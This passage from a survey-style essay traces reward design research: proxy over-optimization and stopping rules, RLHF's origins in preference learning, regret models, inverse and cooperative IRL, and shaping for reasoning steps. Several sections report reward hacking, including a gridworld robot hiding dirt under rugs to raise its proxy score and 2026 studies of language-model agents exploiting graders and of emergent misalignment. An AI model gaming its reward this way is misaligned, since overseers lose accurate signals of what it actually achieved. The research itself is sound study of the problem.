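Once the robot always mops, only more bleach can raise the proxy, so the true reward falls. In general, the possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the visit counts straight in the proxy's direction until they reach a face, then along that face. Each time they change direction, they may start moving away from the true objective.

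This leads to a stopping rule. If the two rewards are treated as vectors and the angle between them is at most θ, the designer stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. In the example, θ is about 53° and the threshold is 1.79. The gain is 2.24 per unit until the robot always mops and 1 afterward, so training stops at the peak.

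The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The rule also requires an upper limit on θ (a type of STARC distance), which designers rarely know.

### Language-model experiments since 2025

A reward model can also be accurate but hard to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a language model is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. The paper's lower limit on training time scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the limit tenfold.

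The variance depends on which answers the language model tends to give, so a reward model that works well for one language model can fail for another. This is the closest language-model counterpart to Booth and colleagues' findings. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, which the older theory of optimal rewards allows.

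Other experiments are closer to those of Pan and colleagues. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of safety gridworlds from 2017 for language models. RL reliably raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden safety score, and sometimes lowered it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that reward hacking in programming tasks appeared only above a certain model size, much like the sudden changes Pan and colleagues found. It appeared only in models whose answers to direct questions showed that they understood what the grader would accept. Such questions might therefore give some warning of hacking, which Pan and colleagues' detectors could not do reliably.

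Researchers have also begun to study whether learning to hack a reward makes a model misbehave in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, follows up Anthropic's 2025 work on this question. Its code, models and data are public.

### Shaping and hacking in one gridworld

Osei built an environment where the gap between the proxy and the true objective is known exactly. The proxy counts cells that do not look dirty, while the true reward counts units of dirt the robot delivers to a bin. When trained only on the proxy and the distance-based shaping reward, the robot hid two units of dirt under rugs and delivered none.

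Osei then added a penalty of 2 for each unit the robot covered and for any unit it was still carrying at the end. Covering dirt now gained 1 and cost 2. Every unit that disappears from view is either in the bin, under a rug or still with the robot, so in any run

rise in proxy = deliveries + penalized events

If a designer allowed at most K penalized events, the proxy's rise could exceed the number of deliveries by at most K. This is a stronger guarantee than the shaping theorem gives, but it requires the designer to know every way of cheating in advance. Osei did not test such a limit. With the fixed penalty, the robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

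Besides the penalty, the second robot had longer training (800 episodes instead of 500), and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back toward that of the first robot. The demonstrations may therefore account for much of the improvement. Both robots also trained on a single layout. Osei writes that the final policy abandoned no dirt, but the totals include one penalized event that involved no covering, so the robot must have picked up a unit and never delivered it.

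### Is overfitting a reward the same as over-optimizing a proxy?

The term "overfitting" appears in both literatures. Pan and colleagues write that capable agents "overfit the proxy reward", and Gao and colleagues call overfitting a special case of Goodhart's law. Booth and colleagues define the term more specifically, calling a reward function overfit to some learning setups if another function gives worse true performance in those setups but better true performance across a wider range. Over-optimization means that true performance falls as the agent optimizes a fixed proxy more strongly.

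| | Overfitting a reward | Over-optimizing a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| What the process selects | A reward function | A policy |
| Score that guides the selection | True performance in the setups tried | The proxy reward |
| Held fixed | The true objective | The true objective and the proxy |
| What varies | Algorithm, settings or environment | Strength of optimization |

In both cases, selection favors whatever scores best on an imperfect measure. But in Booth and colleagues' grid world, a reward of 1 for each step in which the agent is fed is the true objective, so no agent can over-optimize it. An agent that learns poorly from it may still do badly. The boat race has the opposite problem, since any agent that learns well enough to find the lagoon is rewarded for staying there. A better learning algorithm would help with the first problem and worsen the second, and neither result follows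 from the other.

Reward hacking and overfitting can coincide in experiments like those of Pan and colleagues, because network size and training time are part of the learning setup. A proxy reward that works only with small networks might be overfit to them in Booth and colleagues' sense. To show this, researchers would need to find a second reward function that does worse with small networks but better overall.

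Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, found that a reward function can transfer to a new task and still be easy to exploit. Metoyer used an evolutionary search to look for bonuses that would help agents solve small grid puzzles, such as finding a key and opening a door. The three best candidates all scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower on fresh runs than during the search, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the search had partly selected for luck. The winning reward still helped on a puzzle that was not used in the search. But when Metoyer added an action that reset the quantities behind the bonuses, so that agents could collect reward without making progress, the average success rate during training on one puzzle fell from 83% to 14%.

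Metoyer cites the work on optimal rewards and the formal definition of reward hacking, but not the paper by Booth and colleagues. Karwowski and colleagues do not cite that paper either, although they cite the audit of driving rewards, which shares three authors with it.

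## How learning from preference comparisons passed between the communities

The best-documented transfer between the two literatures is a method of training an agent by asking people which of two behaviors they prefer. RL researchers developed it from 2011 onward. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, motivated partly by safety, adopted the method, credited the earlier work and made it work on much harder tasks. It later became a standard way to train language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Since 2022 RL researchers have argued that the method rests on a mistaken assumption about how people choose, and some work on language models and reward hacking now uses their alternative.

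### Ratings and rankings before 2017

In an early method called *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person trained an agent by giving it numerical ratings as it acted (Knox and Stone, 2008). The agent learned to predict the rating for each action it could take, then took the action with the highest predicted rating. In *Tetris* it cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game, learning about ten times as fast as the best programs without a human trainer.

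Knox and Stone assumed that TAMER's trainers already have an action's long-term effects in mind when they rate it. TAMER therefore considered only the next rating, which amounts to a discount factor of 0, rather than adding up ratings over time as an RL agent adds up rewards. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) wanted to spare agents costly trial and error in areas such as driving and investment, and to let people train agents without any expertise in programming or AI.

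In 2011 two teams proposed learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) designed the method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* with swarms of small robots in mind. Simulating a large swarm takes a lot of computation, and real robots differ from one another because of how they were made. An expert may be unable to write a reward for a swarm or demonstrate what it should do, but can often still rank its attempts. The program used these rankings to estimate how good a policy was and to search for a better one. Akrour and colleagues tested it on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

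Cheng and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, used preferences between actions. Their program built on a method that tries out actions in a state and simulates what follows. It learned to rank the actions available in each state from most to least promising.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that the two teams introduced PbRL independently. One of the survey's authors, Eyke Hüllermeier, belonged to the second team, so he knew the work first-hand but also had a stake in who got credit. Both papers appeared in the same volume of conference proceedings, which supports the survey's account. Both teams had the idea of replacing numerical rewards with preferences, but their methods differed. Because both worked in mainstream machine learning, this is another case of duplication within one community.

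Two papers from 2012 developed the idea. *APRIL*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, had the program choose which behaviors to show the expert, so that the expert's answers would be more informative. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli asked for preferences between trajectories. They assumed that the person had a target policy in mind and preferred behavior closer to it, and they used Bayesian inference to estimate that policy. Their experiments used answers simulated from the same assumptions, so they did not show whether the method would work with real people.

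### Christiano and colleagues' version

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined these ideas with deep neural networks. The paper shares two authors with *Concrete Problems*. It starts from tasks such as scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows how to write a good reward, and connects this difficulty to concerns that AI systems might pursue objectives that conflict with human values.

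Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard RL algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward that a reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of video clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

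The reward model gives a number for each step, but people only compare whole clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the total predicted rewards of clips A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. If the person chooses B, training shifts the predicted rewards in B's favor. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers this prediction to 71% and caps any prediction at 95%.

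They first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. Agents learned a good deal in most games but never finished the first level of *Qbert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, they did better than an agent trained with a comparable RL algorithm on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

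The method also took little human time. People needed three to five seconds per comparison, and between 30 minutes and five hours per task. In less than an hour, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which no one had a reward function, using 900 comparisons they made themselves.

Christiano and colleagues found it important to collect comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless repeated volleys. The agent was exploiting a reward model that captured only part of the task, an early example of the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues later measured in language models.

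According to the paper, its algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour and colleagues' work, and its way of collecting feedback "closely follows" Wilson and colleagues. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Data | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Ratings of actions | The rating a person would give each action |
| Akrour and colleagues (2011) | Rankings of whole behaviors | How good a policy is |
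| Cheng and colleagues | Preferences between actions | A ranking of the actions in each state |
| Wilson and colleagues | Simulated preferences between trajectories | The policy a person has in mind |
| Christiano and colleagues | Preferences between short clips | A reward for each step |

Christiano and colleagues (2017) describe scale as their main contribution. Akrour and colleagues' robots could move in at most four independent ways, and their reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. The 2017 robots could move in dozens of ways, and the Atari agents had no hand-chosen features. Short clips also helped the 2017 team collect about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, who asked about whole runs, in less than ten times as much human time. The clips differed less from Wilson and colleagues' queries, which the 2017 paper calls very similar. The safety motive was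 new compared with the 2011 work on swarm robots.

### From PbRL to RLHF

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the name RLHF to papers on language models from 2021 and 2022, and say that it first meant the same thing as PbRL. They also say that Christiano and colleagues, now often cited as founders of RLHF, used the older term. But the main text of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper uses neither name. Its closest phrase is "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback", which describes TAMER and similar work.

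The alignment community also had its own term, "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", which Christiano proposed in 2016 for agents that see their reward on only some of their experiences. *Concrete Problems* discussed the idea, but researchers now seldom use the term.

Researchers still disagree on how PbRL and RLHF differ. Some use PbRL for methods that learn a policy directly from preferences, and RLHF for those that first train a reward model. But the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues counted reward learning as part of PbRL. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader category, which also includes ratings, corrections, advice and comments in ordinary language. By their definition, TAMER is a form of RLHF but not of PbRL, even though it is older than the name RLHF. The two standard surveys complement each other, since Kaufmann and colleagues mainly cover research since 2017 and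 refer readers to Wirth and colleagues for earlier work.

The method changed considerably when it moved to language models. People now compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores each answer as a whole. In RL terms, the prompt is the state and the entire answer is one action, so each clip is a single step long. OpenAI used this approach for text summarization in 2019 and later for ChatGPT, and Meta used it for Llama 2. A more recent alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

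Riad Akrour, who now studies PbRL at the French research institute Inria, wrote "PbRL a.k.a. RLHF" in a talk, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (2024), and noted that the second name is mostly used for training language models. Akrour sorted the methods into those that learn a reward first, including Akrour's own and the 2017 paper's, and those that go straight from preferences to a policy, including DPO and the method in a 2012 paper by Cheng's team. In this scheme, both of the main ways to train language models on preferences have precursors in the work that began in 2011. This does not show that DPO drew on the 2012 paper, and Kaufmann and colleagues say that hardly anyone used the direct approach for a long time between the two.

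Akrour called the 2017 paper one of the first versions of PbRL with deep networks, and listed the "main concessions" that made it possible. The paper's method drew its questions from the agent's recent behavior instead of designing informative behaviors to ask about. It selected the clips on which the predictions of its three reward models differed most. Akrour suspected that this way of choosing wastes questions, because an agent does not need an accurate reward for behavior it will never choose. Deep methods still need more than 500 comparisons, by Akrour's estimate orders of magnitude more than older methods needed. That is too many for one of Akrour's projects, which aims to give farmers personalized crop advice.

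Christiano and colleagues had already conceded much of this criticism, which came from the originator of a rival approach, who might be expected to stress such drawbacks. They called their way of choosing questions crude, found that it did worse than random choice on some tasks, and said that ideally they would estimate the value of each answer, citing *APRIL*. The difference in the number of comparisons is harder to interpret, since the older methods solved much simpler tasks.

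### Reward or regret?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, challenged Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people choose between clips by the reward inside each one. They proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. Where actions have predictable results,

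regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the highest return available from a state. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows two steps toward the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both contain a reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The first clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With regret in place of reward, the formula predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

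Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret would reveal which policies are best, while comparisons based on reward might not. If the agent gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1, the reward in each clip would rise by 4, and the standard model would predict the same choices, even though the best policy would now be to avoid the goal forever.

Chance can cause a similar problem. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the safe option gives 0. Someone who always prefers the clip with more reward ranks winning first, the safe option second and losing last. Their ranking would be the same if winning gave only 9, although the gamble would then be worse on average than the safe option. Skalse and colleagues, who studied what comparisons reveal in the same year, dealt with this by letting people compare probability distributions over runs.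 Knox and colleagues cite that work.

To find out how people actually choose, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a grid, then collected 1,812 preferences between clips. The average prediction error (log loss) was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the reward model of choice and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people gave. The regret model predicted choices best, but it left most of the variation unexplained. Agents trained with it also reached near-optimal performance more often when there were few comparisons, though both models led to near-optimal performance when there were many.

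In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), later published at the AAAI conference, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argued that if people judge by regret, the standard method works so well because it learns something other than a reward. The standard model and the regret model both add up one number per step and compare the totals. In the standard model that number is the reward, and in the regret model it is the action's advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest. An algorithm built to learn a reward will therefore learn the advantage if people judge by regret. Using the exact advantage as a reward is harmless, as the shaping theorem implies, and even makes learning faster.

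Errors in the learned advantage can cause trouble when an agent treats it as a reward. In the example above, a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. Adding 1.5 to both fits comparisons between clips of equal length just as well, but an agent that treats the results as rewards now gains 1 point every time it steps forward and back, so it can loop forever without reaching the goal. An agent that takes the action with the highest advantage would not be affected. The two ways of using the learned advantage gave different results in only 75 of 1,080 runs with simulated preferences. In 73 of those 75, two facts correctly predicted which would do better: whether the agent could gain reward by going in a loop, and whether the best policy ended the task.

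The same argument suggests a new interpretation of RLHF for chatbots. Developers collect preferences in conversations with many turns, but train the model to maximize a learned score for each answer separately, as if the discount factor were 0. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but if they are advantages, choosing the answer with the highest score is correct for any discount factor. Knox and Stone had reasoned similarly about ratings in TAMER, and a 2017 RL method treated people's ratings as advantages. Knox and colleagues thus took an idea that RL researchers had developed for ratings and applied it to comparisons. Their paper is also linked to alignment research through its co-author Anca Dragan, who had helped invent cooperative IRL.

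### Replies and tests since 2024

The regret model assumes that people know what the best action is. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people often have false beliefs about the environment. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. This person will prefer clips of the robot going left. A program that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will infer that something on the left is valuable.

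Their alternative scores a clip by its reward plus the person's estimate of what will follow, even if that estimate is wrong. The program learns the reward and the estimate separately, so in the grid example it can attribute the preference for going left to the false belief. They prove that, under two assumptions, any reward that explains the choices under this model also matches the person's long-term goals. Marklund and Van Roy later used the same model of choice in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The delivery game could not test their objection, because Knox and colleagues had taught the players the rules.

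Marklund and Van Roy also claim support from the 2017 paper, which suggested that its learned rewards gave credit for behavior that usually leads to reward. But the paper suggested this to explain a result from 1,400 simulated comparisons. Those comparisons depended only on the reward inside each clip, so the result isn't evidence of how people choose. The *Enduro* result is better evidence, because people there gave credit for getting closer to other cars.

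How people judge may also depend on how researchers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people fit the preference model instead of fitting the model to people. When people were shown each clip's total reward or its regret, their choices became more consistent with the measure they saw (about 40 people per group). Training people to calculate one of the two measures had a similar effect (ten people per group). This training improved the learned rewards when people were taught regret, but not when they were taught total reward.

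When the trained participants moved to a different game, those who had learned to use total reward kept using it, but those who had learned to use regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired them out. Changing only the wording of the question sometimes worked. Wording had been part of the method from the start, since the 2017 contractors had instructions to judge the actions in a clip and not the agent's situation.

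These results weaken the claim that people naturally judge by regret. The same paper also points out that in a game without chance, regret is equivalent to how much a clip changes the expected final score. The 2022 data from the delivery game therefore can't show whether people were judging the quality of decisions or the outcomes they expected.

Other researchers have redefined regret. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that it should depend on the policy that produced the behavior, because the same step can look good or bad depending on what the agent is likely to do next. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to reasoning in language models. A half-finished solution to a math problem has earned no reward yet, but a reader can see whether it is on the right track. Some training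 methods already score a step by completing the solution many times and counting the correct answers. Kim and colleagues point out that developers often treat this score as a reward, although it is a forecast. They report consistent gains on math benchmarks and on human preference data.

Their theory, which comes from work on training language models, includes a formula for all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Cao and colleagues had proved nearly the same formula in 2021 for IRL, which infers rewards from behavior. Their version has the same shaping terms but no reference policy.

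Regret is also hard to calculate, because it requires knowing the best return available from each state. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) assumes in its proofs that people choose by regret, but its experiments simulate their choices from total reward because regret was intractable in the test environments. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that accounts for future value with fewer assumptions than the regret model. For ordinary chatbot training, the choice between models of preference makes little practical difference, since people compare single answers and, as Knox and colleagues note, the same code works under either interpretation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice to matter more as developers train language models on longer sequences of decisions.

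## How inverse reinforcement learning and reward shaping were taken up in alignment work

Alignment researchers took IRL and the optimal reward problem directly from RL, with shared authors or explicit citations linking the old and new versions, but they changed the questions. IRL began as a way to copy an expert or explain an animal's behavior, and became a model of a machine that serves a person without being given that person's goals. The alignment version of the optimal reward problem concerns fallible designers rather than limited agents. Shaping has carried over less consistently. Some ways of rewarding a language model's reasoning steps meet the conditions of the 1999 theorem, but others can reward the model for padding its answers.

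### Inverse reinforcement learning as imitation

Russell posed the IRL problem in a short 1998 paper whose references include studies of foraging bees, horses switching from a trot to a gallop, and firms' demand for labor. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* named two uses for the method, neither of which concerned AI safety: learning a skill from someone who has it, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimizing.

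Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to teach machines tasks such as driving. They could drive competently, they wrote, but could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. Their method describes driving by a list of features, such as being in the right lane or having just hit another car, and assumes that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of these. It then repeats two steps:

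1. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Train a new policy on those weights and add it to the list.

The process stops when no weights make the expert's return more than slightly higher than the best policy's. Some mixture of the policies then has almost the same average features as the expert, so it earns almost the same return under any weights, including the true ones. The program may never learn the true weights. Given two minutes of simulated driving, it could imitate either a careful driver or one who tried to hit as many cars as possible.

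Paul Christiano later proposed nearly the same scheme on a blog about AI control. One program learns to tell a human's behavior from an AI's, and another learns to produce behavior that the first will classify as human. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano compared the proposal with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and called the correspondence "essentially perfect". Under the definition used here, this is a duplicated result with full credit, whether or not Christiano knew the earlier paper when making the proposal.

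Christiano also examined a case that Abbeel and Ng had ruled out by assumption, in which the agent cannot do everything the human does. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star that the agent cannot reach. The program that distinguishes the human's play from the agent's may learn to treat collecting stars as a sign of a human, and the agent then chases stars and scores badly. Christiano proposed that the person stop collecting stars. According to the post, many safety researchers had ignored imitation because it seemed unable to exceed human ability. Christiano thought it could, because human demonstrators could use AI systems.

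### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned IRL into a two-player game. Russell and Abbeel, who had helped develop IRL, were co-authors and so brought it into alignment work themselves. The paper gives two reasons why ordinary IRL does not align a machine with a person. First, a robot that adopted the reward it inferred from someone's morning routine would try to get coffee for itself. Second, IRL assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it.

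The game works as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a value θ, which describes what the human wants. Only the human sees θ.
2. At each step, the human and the robot see the current state and each choose an action.
3. The two actions and θ determine a reward, which counts equally for both players, and the state changes.

The robot always aims to maximize the human's reward, and it learns about θ because that helps. The human has a reason to teach the robot because teaching also helps maximize that reward.

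In the paper's example, a human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot, expecting expert behavior, would conclude only that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

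| Human makes | Value of human's items | Value of robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 | 51 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert demonstrations are sometimes not the best response to a robot that runs IRL. Their proof uses an example in which the human gives up 0.02 in reward to gain about 4. They also prove that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ, which makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards, demonstrations designed to teach led to better robot behavior than expert ones.

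The paper credits another precursor from planning research, a 2014 model by Alan Fern and colleagues of an assistant that helps a person whose goal it cannot see. Their model treats the person as part of the environment, so the person has no reason to teach the assistant. Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who also worked on the model, had co-written the 2012 preference-learning paper that Christiano's team followed in 2017. The paper's games are now also called "assistance games", a name used in an interview with Hadfield-Menell on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research.

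### Objections to the cooperative version

The 2004 method learned from a person driving in a simulator, while the 2016 experiments simulated the human as well. NIPS (2016) accepted the paper and published its reviews, which include a complaint about the lack of real data. Two reviewers found the theory fairly straightforward, and another doubted two of the proofs.

One reviewer asked whether the result depends on the human and the robot having different abilities. It does in the office-supplies example. If the robot could make only 45 of each item, matching the human's trade-off, making 90 of the better item would never be worse than making 45 of each, so the human with θ at 0.49 would have no reason to make one of each. But teaching still helps in the navigation task, where both players move in the same four directions.

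Solving the game was also slow, because the first general method had to consider a number of actions that grew exponentially with the number of possible rewards. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. They also dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.

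*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) raises a practical objection from robotics. It suggests that people may find it easier to demonstrate a complicated task well than to teach it optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns. If so, some of the advantage in the simulations would disappear with real people. *IRL in General Environments*, an online post, objects to IRL as a whole. Typical IRL algorithms assume a finite set of states and a ready-made record of what the person did, but a machine in the real world would first have to work out which events in its raw data were human actions.

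Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), pointed out that the cooperative game takes place in one environment, so many rewards can still explain what the human does. Their agent learns from the same person across several tasks, which in the most favorable case it designs itself. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state worth 0, and the agent adds a known bonus for staying. The person stays if the state's hidden value plus the bonus is above zero and moves if it is below. Each demonstration therefore halves the possible range for every state at once, and ten demonstrations narrow a value between −1 and 1 to a range of about 0.002.

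Amin and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* and present their work as a mathematical treatment of one concern in a safety literature that had mostly discussed broad issues. The paper is also a sign of movement from RL toward alignment, because its coauthor Singh had earlier helped formulate the optimal reward problem.

### Which reward suits a limited agent?

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg developed the optimal reward problem from 2009 onward. The problem arises because a limited agent may perform best by the designer's measure when trained on a different reward.

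Suppose a robot plans as if it never slips. It loses 1 point for each step, and a fall loses it another 100 points and ends the run. It can reach its goal by a safe route of 14 steps or by a ten-step route along a ledge, where each step has a 2% chance of a fall. The ledge route loses about 27 points on average, but the robot expects to lose only 10 and takes it. With an extra penalty of 1 point for each ledge step, the robot expects to lose 20 points on the ledge and takes the safe route. The designer adds this penalty only to correct for the robot's bad planning, not because ledges are bad in themselves.

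Potential-based shaping could not have fixed this. Both routes start and end in the same places, so without discounting, shaping adds the same total to each, and the robot would still prefer the ledge. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) contrasts shaping with optimal rewards on the same grounds.

*Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) summarizes the work that followed, including the question of whether an agent should use its computing time to improve its reward or to plan its next action. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) applies the problem to an agent's whole lifetime, which can include many attempts at a task. A good reward may then encourage early exploration, even if that lowers the score on the first few attempts.

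### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) keep the two reward functions but place the limitation on the designer instead of the agent. They assume the designer has approximately solved Singh and colleagues' reward design problem for the environments the designer had in mind. The robot then infers from the written reward what the designer probably wanted. Abbeel, Russell and Dragan, three of the co-authors of cooperative IRL, also worked on this paper.

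If w is a candidate for the true reward weights, its probability given the written reward and the training environment is

P(w | written reward, training environment) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here φ counts the features of the behavior that the written reward produces in training, so w·φ is how good that behavior would be if w were correct. β measures how reliable the designer is. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so the written reward is strong evidence for w only if the alternatives would have done worse.

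For example, a training map has two routes to a target, one over four cells of dirt and one over two cells of grass. The designer writes a reward of −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, and leaves lava at 0 because the map has none. The robot considers four possible intentions equally likely, and assumes the designer could have written any of the four as the reward. In all four, the reward for dirt is −1. Let β be 1, and let the robot always take the route with the higher total under the reward it is given.

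| What the designer may want | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 3, lava costs 0 | 25% | 44% |
| Grass costs 3, lava costs 6 | 25% | 44% |
| Grass costs 1, lava costs 0 | 25% | 6% |
| Grass costs 1, lava costs 6 | 25% | 6% |

The written reward sends the robot over the dirt, for a true return of −4 in every row. If the true penalty for grass were 1, the designer could have written a reward that sent the robot over the grass for a return of −2, so the two rows with that penalty become unlikely. The possibilities for lava remain equally likely, because no choice on the training map depended on it.

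Now the robot meets a map where it can cross one cell of dirt and one of lava, or go around over five cells of dirt. Taken literally, the written reward gives −1 for the lava route and −5 for the detour. Averaging over the robot's beliefs gives −4 for the lava route, so the robot would still cross the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around, because the lava route could give −7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan this way, and they acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

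Calculating Z(w) exactly is usually impossible, so the paper offers approximations. In one of them, the robot works out what it would do in training under the written reward, treats that behavior as β expert demonstrations, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them. In the experiments, the method helped the robot avoid lava even when the designer had no label for lava and wrote the reward for raw sensor readings. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes misclassified it as the target.

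The 2017 paper explicitly builds on the optimal reward work, in which a designer could depart from the true objective on purpose. Its definition includes a model of the agent and so allows for this, but its calculations assume a nearly optimal agent. A robot that interpreted the ledge penalty under this assumption could infer that its designer dislikes ledges, and keep avoiding them even after an upgrade taught it to allow for slips. The paper also doesn't cite the 1999 paper on the shaping theorem, which Russell co-wrote.

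The NIPS 2017 reviewers found *Inverse Reward Design* an interesting extension of IRL, but one wanted it tested on a realistic problem with a reward written by a person. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) partly met this request. Participants wrote a separate reward for each environment, and the researchers combined these rewards using the same kind of inference. Compared with writing one reward for all the environments, this took 51% less time on average and led to 70% less regret in new environments. In the grid-world part of the study, the 30 participants tried to reproduce behavior that the researchers showed them, so the rewards they wrote did not reflect their own goals.

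Inverse reward design also returned to the RL literature. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents it as a way to reduce reward hacking, and describes a version that queries the user about states where the robot is unsure. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) credits Singh and colleagues as the source of the reward design problem.

### Shaping rewards for reasoning steps

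A language model that is rewarded only for the final answer to a multi-step problem learns little about which steps helped. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists three kinds of reward for intermediate steps: labels for whether a step is correct, estimates of how promising it is, and shaping. The paper describes the task as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, and rewards are summed without discounting.

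The shaping theorem is easy to apply in this setting. The potential is the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, and each step's reward is the change in that chance. If the chance goes from 0.3 to 0.5, then 0.4, then 1, the steps earn 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6, for a total of 0.7. Every correct answer to this problem earns 0.7 in total and every wrong one earns −0.3, however many steps it takes, so the step rewards preserve the preference for correct answers.

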